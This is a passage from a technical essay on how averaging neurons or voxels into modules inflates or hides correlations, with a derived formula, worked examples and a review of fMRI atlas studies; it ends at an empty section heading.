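Korhonen, Saarimäki and colleagues (2017), in *Consistency of Regions of Interest as nodes of fMRI functional brain networks*, say that single neurons would be the natural nodes of a brain network, but that there are too many of them and scanners can't distinguish them. They describe voxels as 2 to 8 millimetres wide and regions as containing tens to hundreds of voxels. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* puts 16,000 to 24,000 neurons in an fMRI voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres. At that density, even a 2-millimetre cube holds about 128,000 neurons, so the basic unit in fMRI is already a very large group.

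### Neurons have no neighbours

In geography, the effect of merging areas depends on how alike neighbouring areas are. Duque and colleagues rearranged the same values on simulated maps and found that merging changed the variance far more when neighbours differed.

Neurons in a standard layer have no spatial position, because their numbering is arbitrary. Swapping two of them along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains. The order of the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is also arbitrary, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*. Neuron 501 isn't next to neuron 502 in any useful sense, so a contiguous zone of census tracts has no direct counterpart among neurons.

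Engineers can give a model the spatial map it otherwise lacks. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) placed the units of each layer of a small transformer on a square grid and trained the model both to predict text and to make nearby units behave alike. They then mapped the difference between each unit's responses to verbs and to nouns. They measured clustering with Moran's I, which is near 0 for a random arrangement and near 1 when neighbours are almost identical. It was 0.96 for a map of human fMRI data, 0.48 for their model and 0.11 for the same model trained without the spatial rule.

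They also blurred the models' activations to imitate how a voxel pools nearby neurons. This raised the ordinary model's score from 0.11 to 0.60, even though its grid positions meant nothing. Some of the resemblance between neighbouring voxels in a brain scan could likewise come from the measurement. Neighbouring voxels also share a blood supply, which adds to the resemblance by an unknown amount.

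Neurons have no map, so no rule about touching borders limits how they can be grouped. A hundred neurons can form ten modules of ten in about 6.5 × 10⁸⁵ ways. The architecture offers some substitutes for a map. Layers come in a fixed order, and in Llama-3.1-8B each set of four attention heads shares some of its weights. Li and colleagues found that correlations averaged 0.36 in absolute value between heads in the same set and 0.18 between heads in different sets of the same layer. These sets are a bit like neighbourhoods, but nothing similar exists for the neurons in a standard MLP.

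### Grouping is a choice

Census offices publish totals partly to protect privacy, and brain scanners merge neurons because they can't resolve them individually. Gandica and colleagues note that maps of the human brain's connections exist only in merged form, so nobody can compute their index for those maps. In a neural network, an analyst who has a module-level correlation can also compute the unit-level one. Robinson's readers often had only the state totals, so an ecological fallacy about a network's neurons is much easier to avoid than one about immigrants.

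However, researchers who can see every unit still have to choose which units to use. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes how features split when researchers train a larger dictionary. In one case, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three, for letters, digits and encoded characters. The original feature was in effect a small module, and a still larger dictionary might split the three again. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against the levels above and below. They cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded the neurons that were individually selective for an animal's task and could still read out the task from the rest. An analysis of single neurons could have missed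 the task information in those remaining neurons.

The ability to intervene is probably the biggest advantage over geography. A geographer can't usually raise the rents in one tract to see what happens to delinquency. Neuroscientists can use light to control genetically targeted neurons, a technique called optogenetics. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with activation patching, in which researchers replace a model's activations at a chosen point. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says they can do this in a model "at any point and any time".

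Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers remove attention heads, later parts of the model partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A small effect from removing a head therefore doesn't show that the head was unimportant.

An analyst who intervenes on a module must also decide how to divide the change among its neurons, a decision that doesn't arise with a single neuron. To raise the mean of a hundred neurons by 1, the analyst can raise each of them by 1 or raise just one by 100. Each neuron adds its own vector to the residual stream, so the two interventions will generally change the residual stream in different directions, even though the module signal is the same.

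## When does averaging produce a strong link between two modules?

In the four-neuron example, which was extreme, averaging raised the correlation from 0.2 to 1. A short formula gives the size of the increase for any two modules, using only the unit-level correlation, the number of units in each module and each module's within-module consistency.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose we standardise every unit by subtracting its average over the tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. Every unit then has a variance of 1, so the covariance of two units equals their correlation. The module signal is the plain average of the standardised units in the module.

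The correlation between two module signals is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, so deriving it requires the covariance and the variance of each signal.

If modules A and B have two units each, the covariance of their averages is a quarter of the sum of four covariances: A1 with B1, A1 with B2, A2 with B1, and A2 with B2. This is the mean correlation over all the pairs, which is the unit-level correlation, r_AB. The same holds for modules of any size.

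The variance of a module signal is its covariance with itself, so it is also a mean over pairs. This time both units come from the same module, and each unit also gets paired with itself. A module of n units has n² such pairs. In n of them a unit meets itself, and the correlation is 1. The other n(n − 1) have a mean correlation of c, the module's consistency. The variance is therefore

v = [n + n(n − 1)c] / n² = [1 + (n − 1)c] / n

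and the module-level correlation is

r_AB / √(v_A × v_B)

The quantity v is the share of a unit's variance that remains after averaging. If all the units in a module are identical, c is 1 and v is 1, so averaging changes nothing. If they are unrelated, c is 0 and v is 1/n. If they partly cancel each other, v is below 1/n. In the four-neuron example, both modules had n = 2 and c = −0.6, so v was 0.2 in each, and 0.2 divided by 0.2 is 1.

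The formula is exact even if activations don't follow a bell curve, and regardless of how the correlations of individual pairs are spread around their mean.

If r_AB is exactly zero, the module-level correlation is also zero, however heterogeneous the modules are, because averaging only rescales a link that already exists.

Averaging doesn't inflate chance correlations either, because the number of tokens stays the same. With 49,152 independent tokens, the correlation between two unrelated units would typically differ from zero by about 0.0045, and so would the correlation between the averages of two unrelated sets of 100 units.

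In a real network, though, r_AB is unlikely to be exactly zero. All the units in a layer read from the same residual stream, so anything that affects the whole stream will probably affect most of them at least slightly.

### The same weak link in two kinds of module

Suppose modules A and B have 100 units each, and the average correlation between a unit in A and a unit in B is 0.04. If the consistency of both modules is 0.05, v is 0.0595 and the modules correlate at 0.67. If it is 0.5, v is 0.505 and the modules correlate at 0.08, even though the average correlation between their units is still 0.04.

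Under the formula, averaging can produce a stronger link between two modules when the units within each module have little in common. Averaging then removes nearly everything, so a faint component that both modules share can make up most of what remains. If the units within a module have a lot in common, averaging preserves all of it, including what is unrelated to the other module, which may be most of it.

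Module size also matters. This table gives the module-level correlation for a unit-level correlation of 0.02 when both modules have the same size and consistency.

| Units per module | Consistency 0.02 | Consistency 0.1 | Consistency 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

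Down each column, the correlation rises with module size and then levels off at r_AB / √(c_A × c_B). This is the modules' version of the scale effect. *Pooling and correlated neural activity* (Rosenbaum, Trousdale and Josić, 2010) describes this limit as the ratio of the correlation between two groups of neurons to the correlation within them. Modules with a consistency of 0.5 reach the limit with about ten units, while those with a consistency of 0.02 need thousands.

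The formula also limits the average unit-level correlation, r_AB. Because no correlation can exceed 1, r_AB can't exceed √(v_A × v_B). For two modules of 100 units with a consistency of 0.05, that ceiling is about 0.06. So even when two large heterogeneous modules are strongly linked, the average link between their units must be very weak. An analyst who sees a correlation of 0.67 between two such modules would be wrong to assume that their units correlate at anything like 0.67.

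### Why random modules correlate

If every pair among 1,000 neurons correlates at 0.02 and the neurons are split at random into two modules of 500, the unit-level correlation and both consistencies are 0.02. This makes v about 0.022, and the modules correlate at 0.91. Any other random split into two modules of 500 gives the same correlation. Two random modules of these neurons need only 49 members each to correlate at 0.5.

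By contrast, when geographers group people at random, the expected correlation doesn't change. In *Rules for Random Aggregation*, Steel and Holt (1996) derived the same result for means, variances and regression coefficients.

Both results can come from the same table of activations, such as one with 50,000 tokens. If we sort the tokens at random into 100 groups of 500, average each neuron over each group, and correlate two neurons across the groups, the expected correlation is still about 0.02. With only 100 groups, though, a single attempt could easily give −0.1 or 0.1. If we instead sort the neurons at random into two groups of 500 and average the neurons in each group for every token, the correlation between the two averages is 0.91.

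Each neuron's activation is the sum of a shared component, which has the same value in every neuron at a given token, and a private component. The shared component accounts for 2% of each neuron's variance. Averaging over 500 random tokens divides the variance of both components by 500, so their proportions stay the same. Averaging over 500 neurons reduces only the private variance, from 0.98 to about 0.002, because the shared component doesn't differ between neurons. The shared component's variance stays at 0.02, which is 91% of the variance of the module signal.

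Economists met this problem when they added up households and firms. Granger (1987) pointed out in *Implications of Aggregation with Common Factors* that factors common to many households or firms largely determine the totals, even if those factors "may be very unimportant at the microlevel".

Adding irrelevant neurons to two modules does surprisingly little to weaken the correlation between them. Rosenbaum and colleagues calculated the correlation between two pools that each contain some correlated neurons and some that are independent of all others. With 250 neurons in each pool and all pairs correlated at 0.05, the pools correlate at 0.93. Adding 250 independent neurons to each pool, so that half of each pool contributes only noise, lowers this to 0.87.

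If the neurons throughout a layer share a weak component, large modules drawn from that layer without regard to function will nearly all correlate strongly with one another. This is the main reason to compare a module-level correlation with the correlations that random regrouping produces.

### Ten misplaced units

A strong link can also come from a few units in the wrong module. Suppose A and B have 100 units each, and B's units correlate with each other at 0.5. Ten of A's units belong with B, because they correlate at 0.5 with each other and with every unit in B. A's other 90 units have no relation to B or to those ten.

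The average correlation between units is 0.05, because 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs correlate at 0.5 and the other 9,000 at zero. The correlation between the module averages depends on the 90 units that are uncorrelated with B.

If the other 90 units in A are also uncorrelated with each other, the two modules correlate at 0.58. The ten stray units are correlated with one another, so their activity adds up, while the activity of the other 90 mostly averages out. The stray units make up 10% of A's units but account for 38% of the variance of its signal. If the other 90 instead correlate with each other at 0.5, the stray units account for about 1% of the variance, and the correlation between the modules falls to 0.11.

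Moving the ten units to B, where they belong, reduces the link to exactly zero in both cases. This is a zoning effect, and it is large in the heterogeneous module, where reassigning a tenth of the module's units removes a correlation of 0.58.

That 0.58 reflects B's relation to ten units that somebody placed in A, so a researcher who reads it as a relation between A's function and B's function is misled. Hand-made groups seem especially prone to this error, since a person who merges features by reading their descriptions can easily include a few that don't fit, as Ameisen and colleagues did with the "synergy" feature in their Michael Jordan supernode.

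The formula gives the same result here as it would if all 10,000 pairs correlated at 0.05, because it uses only the mean. We would describe what A does quite differently in the two cases.

### When averaging hides a link

Averaging can also hide a strong relation. Suppose B is as before, and 50 of A's units correlate with every unit in B at 0.5 while the other 50 correlate with every unit in B at −0.5. Within A, units of the same kind correlate at 0.5 and units of opposite kinds at −0.5. Every unit in A is strongly related to B, but the positive and negative correlations cancel, so r_AB and the module-level correlation are both zero. Averaging the two halves of A separately gives correlations with B of 0.99 and −0.99.

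The cancellation is sensitive to small changes in A's makeup. The modules correlate at 0.70 if 55 of A's units are positive and 45 negative, and at −0.70 if those numbers are swapped. Replacing ten of A's positive units with negative ones can therefore reverse the sign of a strong link. Robinson's correlation between immigration and illiteracy also changed sign, but the cause there was how people were distributed between states.

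Brains have a natural version of this. Some neurons excite the cells they connect to and others inhibit them, so a cell's voltage depends on a sum with both positive and negative terms. Rosenbaum and colleagues simulated two cells that shared no inputs. When excitatory inputs correlated with each other at 0.05, and so did inhibitory ones, but the two kinds were unrelated, the voltages of the two cells correlated at 0.77. When excitatory inputs also correlated with inhibitory ones at 0.05, the correlation between the voltages fell to 0.01. (They adjusted the firing rates and connection strengths to keep excitation and inhibition in balance.)

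Low consistency can therefore mean either that a module's units are mostly unrelated or that they are closely related but with opposite signs. In the example with 50 positive and 50 negative units, A's consistency is −0.005, almost the same as for 100 unrelated units, so c alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

### Very active units, and lengths instead of averages

This assumes standardised units. If the analyst averages raw activations, each pair's correlation counts in proportion to the product of the two units' standard deviations, in both the numerator and the denominator. Rosenbaum and colleagues give this weighted version because an electrode picks up nearby neurons more strongly than distant ones.

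A highly variable unit can dominate a module's average. Suppose 99 of A's 100 units have a standard deviation of 1, the other has a standard deviation of 20, and all are uncorrelated. The variable unit supplies 80% of the variance of the average. If B has the same makeup and the two variable units correlate at 0.5, this one pair produces a correlation of 0.40 between the modules, even if every other pair of units is uncorrelated. The mean correlation between a unit in A and a unit in B is then only 0.00005.

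*Composite Scores*, a chapter of a psychometrics textbook, describes the same problem with test batteries. Adding up scores that are on different scales gives the most weight to the score with the largest standard deviation, even if that isn't intended. The chapter recommends standardising the scores first in most cases, which is probably sensible for neurons too.

Standardising prevents high-variance units from dominating the average over the whole text, but it lets rarely active features dominate it on single tokens. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is 0.01, so its standardised activation on that one token is about 100. In a module of 100 units, this feature raises the average by 1 on that token, which is about four standard deviations of the module signal if the consistency is 0.05.

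Smaller differences in weighting matter less. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) discusses the statistician Samuel Wilks's theorem that almost any two weighted sums of the same variables correlate highly under common circumstances. For example, suppose a module has 100 units, and one average counts the first 50 double while another counts the last 50 double. The two averages correlate at 0.8 if the units are unrelated, at 0.97 if their consistency is 0.05, and at 0.998 if it is 0.5. But the theorem applies to two weightings of the same variables, so it doesn't imply that the averages of two different modules should correlate. It also doesn't ensure that two weightings will agree when one unit has 400 times the variance of the others.

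The formula needs a bigger change when the module signal is a norm (the length of a vector). A squared norm is a sum of squares, so the formula still works for squared norms if we replace each unit's activation with its square. Squares are never negative, so positive and negative units no longer cancel. Norms can therefore pick up links that cancellation removes from averages.

But a norm can also produce a link when the unit-level correlation is zero. Suppose A and B have 100 units each, and their activations are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero, except that on half of the tokens every activation in both modules is doubled. No two units are correlated, and neither are the averages of A and B. The norms of A and B correlate at about 0.95, because both are roughly twice as large on the same tokens.

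Li and colleagues worried about a similar problem, because the signals in their network of attention heads are lengths. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, which they say inflates the correlations within a layer "by orders of magnitude". To correct for this, they fit a straight line that predicts each head's signal from the length of the residual-stream vector, subtract the prediction, and correlate what is left. This removes one shared component, but others, such as topic or token position, will remain to the extent that they aren't reflected in that length.

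### Electrodes and test batteries

Neuroscientists had to deal with pooled signals decades ago, because an electrode in the brain often picks up several neurons that the researcher can't tell apart. Bedenbaugh and Gerstein (1997), in *Multiunit Normalized Cross Correlation Differs from the Average Single Unit Normalized Correlation*, recorded from the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. They found that small clusters of neurons correlated more strongly with each other than single neurons did. To explain this, they studied how the correlation grows with the number of neurons in a cluster, and derived the formula for two clusters of equal size and consistency:

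n × r_AB / [1 + (n − 1)c]

They concluded that pooled signals can detect a relation between neurons more sensitively than single neurons can. But they also concluded that a change in the correlation between two electrodes is hard to interpret, because it can come from the number of neurons on each electrode, the correlation between neurons on the same electrode, or the correlation between neurons on different electrodes.

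Rosenbaum and colleagues modelled an experiment that used dyes to make the voltage of neurons in the visual cortex visible. Each pixel of the recording was a quarter of a millimetre wide and pooled about 12,500 neurons. In the model, showing the animal an image substantially changed the correlations between individual neurons, but the correlations between pixels stayed the same.

Suppose r_AB is 0.04 and c is 0.05. With 12,500 neurons per pixel, the formula gives a correlation between pixels of 0.80. If the image doubles both r_AB and c, the correlation stays at 0.80. If the image instead raises r_AB to 0.06 and c to 0.10, the correlation between pixels falls to 0.60, even though neurons in different pixels have become more correlated.

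The same problem could arise when a researcher compares a language model before and after further training. If the link between two modules weakens, units in one module may have become less correlated with units in the other, or the units within each module may have become more alike. The researcher can't tell which from the module-level correlation alone and has to look at the individual units.

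Psychologists use the formula too. *Composite Scores* gives an example with two composites of two tests each. The tests in the first composite correlate with each other at 0.30, and those in the second at 0.56. The four correlations between a test in one composite and a test in the other are 0.35, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.48. The composites correlate at 0.58, which is higher than any of these four.

Psychologists consider this a benefit because they think of a test score as a true score plus error. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that comes from the true score. In another of the chapter's examples, three tests with reliabilities of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.76 combine into a composite with a reliability of 0.92. The composite is more reliable than any single test because the tests' errors are unrelated and average out. But when the least reliable test gets four times the weight of the most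 reliable one, the composite's reliability drops to 0.88, the same as the best test alone.

### Is the amplified part the signal or a nuisance?

When every pair of units correlates at c, the formula for random modules becomes nc / [1 + (n − 1)c]. This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how reliable a test becomes as they add items. For example, 500 questions that correlate with one another at only 0.02 make a test with a reliability of 0.91. If two random halves of a long questionnaire correlate at 0.91, psychologists treat the correlation as evidence that the questions measure something in common, not as spurious.

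There is a good case for interpreting modules the same way. Many neurons could each carry a signal of whether a text is in French that is too weak to detect in any single neuron. Averaging 500 of them would then recover a real property of the network that analyzing neurons one at a time would probably miss. Granger makes a similar point about economies, that a study of individual households may fail to detect the common factors that determine how the totals move. On this view, amplification and noise reduction are the same operation, so amplification is no objection to averaging for a researcher who wants to reduce noise.

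As in the four-neuron example, the faint trace could equally be token position or the overall size of the activations, and every number in the formula would be the same. Whether the amplified component is what the researcher was looking for depends on what it is and on the research question. Token position, for example, would be a useful finding for someone studying how models keep track of position.

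Psychologists can also trust a composite more, because they combine tests that they already have reason to think measure the same ability. An analyst who groups neurons by layer has no such reason. Even in psychology, high reliability only shows that the items share something. A questionnaire about anxiety could be very reliable because some people tick high numbers on every question, whatever it asks.

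How widely the component is shared also matters. If French raises the activity of nearly every unit in the network, then A shares its response to French with every other module, not just B. The correlation between A and B would be accurate, but it wouldn't show anything specific to those two modules. Drawing an edge between them in a diagram of the network would be misleading if readers were left to infer that they work together.

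Rosenbaum and colleagues also suggest considering what the rest of the network receives. A neuron in the brain adds up the input from thousands of others, so neurons pool signals just as electrodes do. In one of their simulations, cells that shared no inputs fired independently when those inputs were independent, but became highly synchronised when the inputs correlated at just 0.05. The correlation that pooling amplified therefore affected the cells downstream. They add that downstream cells may be insensitive to the exact pattern of correlations between pairs, because the pooled input drives them.

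This argument applies only partly to transformers. Later components receive weighted sums of what earlier neurons write to the residual stream, not plain averages. Each neuron's weight in the sum depends on how its output vector lines up with the later component's weights, and it can be negative. Suppose a later neuron reads the 500 neurons of a random module with weights of equal size and random sign. The shared component then typically makes up about 2% of the variance of that neuron's input, the same as in a single neuron of the module. Two modules' averages can therefore correlate at 0.91 even if no later component receives anything like either average.

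## What has brain imaging found about averaging voxels into regions?

In practice, the effect of averaging depends on how alike the units within a module are. Brain imaging has plenty of data on this, because fMRI researchers routinely average voxels into regions, and some have checked what the averaging does.

### Regions, atlases and functional connectivity

An fMRI scanner typically records a value for each voxel every second or two. A region of interest (ROI) is a module made of voxels, usually neighbours, and an atlas is a map that assigns voxels to regions.

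Researchers call the correlation between two regions' signals their functional connectivity. The term can mislead, because the signals of two regions with no nerve fibres between them will still correlate if a third region drives both. The correlations between all pairs of regions form a network, and researchers usually keep only its strongest links.

According to *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics*, predefined atlases are perhaps the most common way to choose the nodes of a human brain network. The Automated Anatomical Labeling (AAL) atlas follows the main folds of a single person's brain, and researchers stretch other people's scans to match it. The Harvard-Oxford atlas combines the anatomy of many people. The Brainnetome atlas is also based on which parts of the brain have similar connections.

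### How alike are the voxels in a region?

Korhonen and colleagues tested these three atlases on 13 people who lay still in a scanner for about six minutes, and computed each region's within-module consistency. The table combines their results with the consistency figures from the preprint of the study, *Consistency of Regions of Interest as nodes of functional brain networks* (2017).

| | Harvard-Oxford | AAL | Brainnetome |
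|---|---|---|---|
| Number of regions | 138 | 116 | 246 |
| Voxels in the median region | 88 | 157 | 63 |
| Mean correlation, voxels in the same region | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Mean correlation, voxels in different regions | 0.073 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| Most common consistency | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Highest consistency | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Voxels in the same region are only slightly more correlated with each other than voxels in different regions. The two sets of correlations overlap heavily, and many pairs of voxels within a region have a correlation near or below zero. Brainnetome has a higher average correlation than the other atlases, but its overlap is just as large. Results from 28 people in a public dataset were very similar.

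Some of the most consistent regions are tiny, with ten voxels or fewer. In the two anatomical atlases, larger regions tended to be less consistent (the correlations between size and consistency were −0.35 and −0.38), as one would expect if adjacent voxels resemble each other and distant ones don't. Blurring the scans, a common step before analysis, made practically every region more consistent, but the least consistent regions were still only half as consistent as the most consistent ones.

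Putting these averages into the formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the correlation between two typical regions. For two Harvard-Oxford regions of median size, the estimate is about 0.35, even though a voxel in one and a voxel in the other correlate at only 0.073 on average. The estimate is 0.34 for AAL and 0.24 for Brainnetome. So a correlation of 0.3 between two regions may be no higher than is typical for that atlas.

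### Strong links between inconsistent regions

Korhonen and colleagues then compared voxel-level and region-level correlations for every pair of regions. The voxel-level correlation (the unit-level correlation, with voxels as the units) never exceeded the average consistency of the two regions. Region-level correlations had almost no relation to consistency in the Brainnetome atlas and a weak negative one in the other two atlases. Some pairs of inconsistent regions were strongly correlated even though their voxels were only weakly correlated.

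Pairs with a voxel-level correlation of 0.2 could have a region-level correlation as high as 0.6. By the formula, two regions of 88 voxels would show this increase if each had a consistency of about 0.33. That is above average for Harvard-Oxford, so the increase doesn't require unusually heterogeneous regions. The region-level correlation also levelled off early, so two links that look equally strong between regions can differ a lot between voxels.

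Korhonen and colleagues attribute the strong links to a shared component that averaging amplifies, but they are careful about what follows from this. The shared component could be an artifact or real brain activity, and so could the parts that averaging removes. They say that their results can't settle whether links between inconsistent regions are spurious or are true correlations that emerged once the noise was gone. (The abstract is less careful, and says that averaging results in "spurious links".)

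When Korhonen and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.25% of links (about 24 of 9,453 in the Harvard-Oxford atlas), the more consistent regions had more of them. When they kept the strongest 20% (about 1,900 in that atlas), this relation disappeared in both anatomical atlases. The problem therefore looks smaller for studies that keep only the very strongest links, because they rely mostly on consistent regions. Doubtful links become more common as the cutoff drops.

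### Simulations with a known answer

Korhonen and colleagues couldn't identify the spurious links because nobody knows the brain's true network. In a simulation, researchers choose the true network. Smith and colleagues at Oxford published *NetSim*, 28 sets of simulated fMRI data with known networks, in 2011. They added realistic problems to the data and checked which methods could still recover the links.

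Plain correlation generally did quite well. The most striking failure occurred when the regions' boundaries didn't match the simulated areas, which mixed signals from different areas. The group called this "extremely damaging" and advised great caution about results that depend on anatomical atlases.

Mixing does so much harm because it can make unrelated brain areas look correlated. If two areas are equally variable and unrelated, and a misplaced boundary gives each region a signal that is 80% from its own area and 20% from the other, the two regions correlate at 0.47. The ten misplaced units in the previous section caused trouble in the same way.

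More elaborate methods are also vulnerable, including partial correlation, which was one of the best performers in the simulations overall. It measures how strongly two regions correlate after removing the influence of the other regions. Suppose areas A and B correlate at 0.36 only because each correlates at 0.6 with a third area, C. If C's region contains only C, the partial correlation between A and B is correctly zero. If the region is an equal mixture of C and some unrelated area, the partial correlation is 0.22. A poorly drawn region can therefore produce a false link between two well-drawn regions.

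The simulations show that bad boundaries can ruin a network, but not how bad the boundaries of real atlases are. Park, Ko and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Node-Inhomogeneity Effects on the Functional Brain Network Properties*, looked for such boundaries in scans of 138 people. They used the correlations between voxels to split the 90 AAL regions of the cerebrum into 372 more uniform subregions.

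Averaging voxels into regions produced both kinds of error, hiding some correlations and exaggerating others. The precentral gyrus, a strip of brain that controls movement, has separate parts for the hand, the foot, the face and so on. Its average signal barely correlated with that of the calcarine sulcus, a visual area (about 0.02), although several of their subregions correlated significantly. The precentral gyrus and the visual cortex had a statistically reliable correlation as whole regions (about 0.27) but only weak ones between subregions. Both figures are converted from standardised scores.

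Park and colleagues treat the subregions as the correct answer, which is questionable because the subregions' boundaries were drawn using data from the same scans. The formula also predicts weaker correlations between smaller, more consistent modules, which partly explains the weak correlations between subregions. These weak correlations don't by themselves prove that the link between the whole regions was false.

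### What happens with a different atlas?

If region boundaries distort the links, results should change with the atlas. Messé (2019), in *Parcellation influence on the connectivity‐based structure–function relationship in the human brain*, reviews earlier work and finds that the broad organisation of brain networks holds across atlases, but many specific measurements change.

One of the earlier experiments divided the brains of 30 people at seven resolutions, from 84 regions to 4,320. At every resolution, the researchers reached the same conclusion about whether the brain is a small-world network (one with tight clusters but only a few steps between any two nodes) and whether it is scale-free (one in which a few nodes have a very large share of the links). But the number of steps between nodes, the amount of clustering and the distribution of links all varied considerably with resolution.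 The differences between people on these measures also varied considerably, so which of two people has the more clustered brain network could depend on the number of regions. This matters more for most research, since a change that shifted everyone's score by the same amount would be harmless.

Bryce, Flournoy and colleagues (2021), in *Brain parcellation selection*, tested how the choice of atlas affects measured differences between individuals. They applied eight atlases to brain scans from two groups of young people, 122 aged 8 to 17 and 330 aged 3 to 21. They measured how strongly regions correlated within each of four large-scale networks, including the default network. All eight atlases captured the four networks about equally well, but the measurements didn't agree reliably across atlases, even for networks with the same name. The choice of atlas also changed how strongly connectivity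 appeared to depend on age, poverty and cognitive ability, by enough to alter the conclusions.

Park and colleagues had been more optimistic, arguing that an anatomical atlas is usually acceptable for comparing groups as long as a study uses the same atlas throughout, because the errors should affect everybody similarly. On most network measures, people who scored high with the AAL regions also scored high with the 372 subregions, and comparisons of men and women were almost the same with either map. But they tested only two maps, one nested inside the other, and made only one comparison of groups, so their results can't outweigh what Bryce and colleagues found.

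The argument also assumes that the atlas fits both groups equally well. If functional areas lie in slightly different places in people with psychosis, a standard atlas will mix their signals differently, which can look like abnormal connectivity. Levi, Chopra and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of using group-averaged or individualized brain parcellations*, compared a standard atlas with regions fitted to each person's brain in 121 people with early psychosis and 57 without. They concluded that a substantial fraction of the abnormal connectivity in earlier studies of psychosis may come from the atlas, although the two approaches agreed about differences between large-scale networks. Sohn, Yoo and colleagues (2015), in *Influence of ROI selection on resting state functional connectivity*, had already reported that fitting regions to individuals changes the apparent effects of ageing.

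Bryce and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with several atlases. Van der Pal, Douw and colleagues review methods in *Tell me why* and conclude that no single approach recovers the brain's true network and that the choice should depend on the research question. Lee and colleagues gave political scientists similar advice about choosing areas.

### Real atlases against random ones

An atlas should at least do better than random boundaries. Messé tested this with 144 atlases and scans of 94 adults. For each atlas, Messé made 20 random ones with the same number of regions by scattering points over the brain's surface and assigning every location to the nearest point. These random regions are compact patches, unlike the groups formed by randomly regrouping neurons.

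The test measured how well functional connectivity matches the brain's physical wiring, as estimated from another kind of scan. The number of regions mattered most, and the match generally got worse as that number increased. More than 90% of atlas pairs differed significantly. But the random atlases came surprisingly close to the real ones, and Messé concluded that the choice of atlas is "most likely a matter of convenience" and that 200 to 300 regions is a good compromise.

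That conclusion is a bit too strong. Nearby regions tend to have both strong wiring and strong correlations, whatever the boundaries, so distance alone produces much of the match between the two. After Messé removed the effect of distance from the wiring data, many of the real atlases did better than the random ones. So the anatomists' boundaries seem to contain some information about function, which the effect of distance can hide.

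Messé also recomputed everything using only 60 points from each region, and the functional connectivity hardly changed. This fits the formula, since with a consistency of 0.2, averaging 60 voxels already gives 94% of the correlation that an unlimited number would give.

Nurmi, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *Node-reconfiguring multilayer networks of human brain function*, compared the consistency of atlas regions with that of random compact regions. They measured how much the correlations within regions differ from those between regions, on a scale where 0 means that the two distributions are identical. The Brainnetome atlas scored 0.155 and the random regions scored 0.140. Most of an atlas region's consistency may therefore come from its voxels being close together. Neurons in a standard layer have no neighbours, so a random module of neurons does not gain consistency in this way.

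### Do regions stay the same from one moment to the next?

A boundary that fits perfectly at one time might not fit later. Ryyppö, Glerean and colleagues (2018), in *Regions of Interest as nodes of dynamic functional brain networks*, scanned 13 people while they listened to music, divided each recording into five overlapping windows of 80 samples, and tested five atlases. The overall distribution of consistency across regions was the same in every window, but the consistency of individual regions changed by up to about 30% from one window to the next. In one person, a region at the back of the brain behaved as a single block for two windows and then split into two clusters.

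The links changed as well. Ryyppö and colleagues listed each region's 35 most strongly linked neighbours in every window and compared successive lists using the Jaccard index, the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The least stable regions had an index of 0.25. The paper describes this as replacing 75% of the neighbours, but two lists of 35 with that index share 14, so 60% were replaced. The most stable regions had an index of 0.55, so they kept about 25 of their 35 neighbours.

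Some of this turnover is probably estimation error. A correlation calculated from 80 independent samples is typically off by about 0.1, and successive fMRI samples aren't independent, so the error is larger. A region's thirtieth and fortieth strongest links may easily swap places from this error alone. Ryyppö and colleagues acknowledge that connectivity can appear to fluctuate even when the underlying process is stable, and that they didn't test their results against a model of such a process.

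Consistency also differs a lot between studies that use the same atlas, so a region doesn't have one fixed value. The most common value for Brainnetome was 0.25 in the six-minute scans of people at rest, but only 0.12 in the recordings with music. Differences in scanning, processing and what people were doing may each explain part of the gap.

Nurmi and colleagues responded by giving up fixed regions. They scanned 25 people listening to an audiobook, taking ten samples a second, and drew new regions for every eight-second window. Their algorithm starts from about 246 seed voxels and grows each region one neighbouring voxel at a time, preferring voxels that keep the regions consistent and leaving out those that don't fit well anywhere. Each window becomes one layer of a larger network. Links within a layer are correlations between regions, and links between successive layers measure how many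 voxels an old region shares with a new one.

The new regions had a mean consistency of 0.37, compared with 0.14 for Brainnetome's, and 20% of them had a consistency above 0.5, compared with 1.4% of Brainnetome's. Leaving out voxels that lower consistency could have produced this difference by itself. To test this, Nurmi and colleagues removed the least consistent Brainnetome regions until a similar number of voxels remained, but the Brainnetome mean rose only to 0.19.

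High consistency is still weak evidence here, because the new regions were drawn from the same data used to measure it. A better test is to keep the boundaries from one window and measure consistency in the next. Consistency dropped notably in this test. Nurmi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the brain's functional areas rearrange within seconds, and they point out that Brainnetome and random regions showed no such drop.

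But nobody had fitted those regions to the data, so selection hadn't inflated their correlations. An algorithm that searches eight seconds of data for voxels that rise and fall together will include some that did so by chance, and their correlations would fall in the next window even if the brain hadn't changed. Nurmi and colleagues have better evidence in the regions that broke up and later returned to nearly their original shape, since this would rarely happen by chance alone. Areas seem likely to shift to some extent, but the drop between windows probably overstates how much.

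### Why researchers still average

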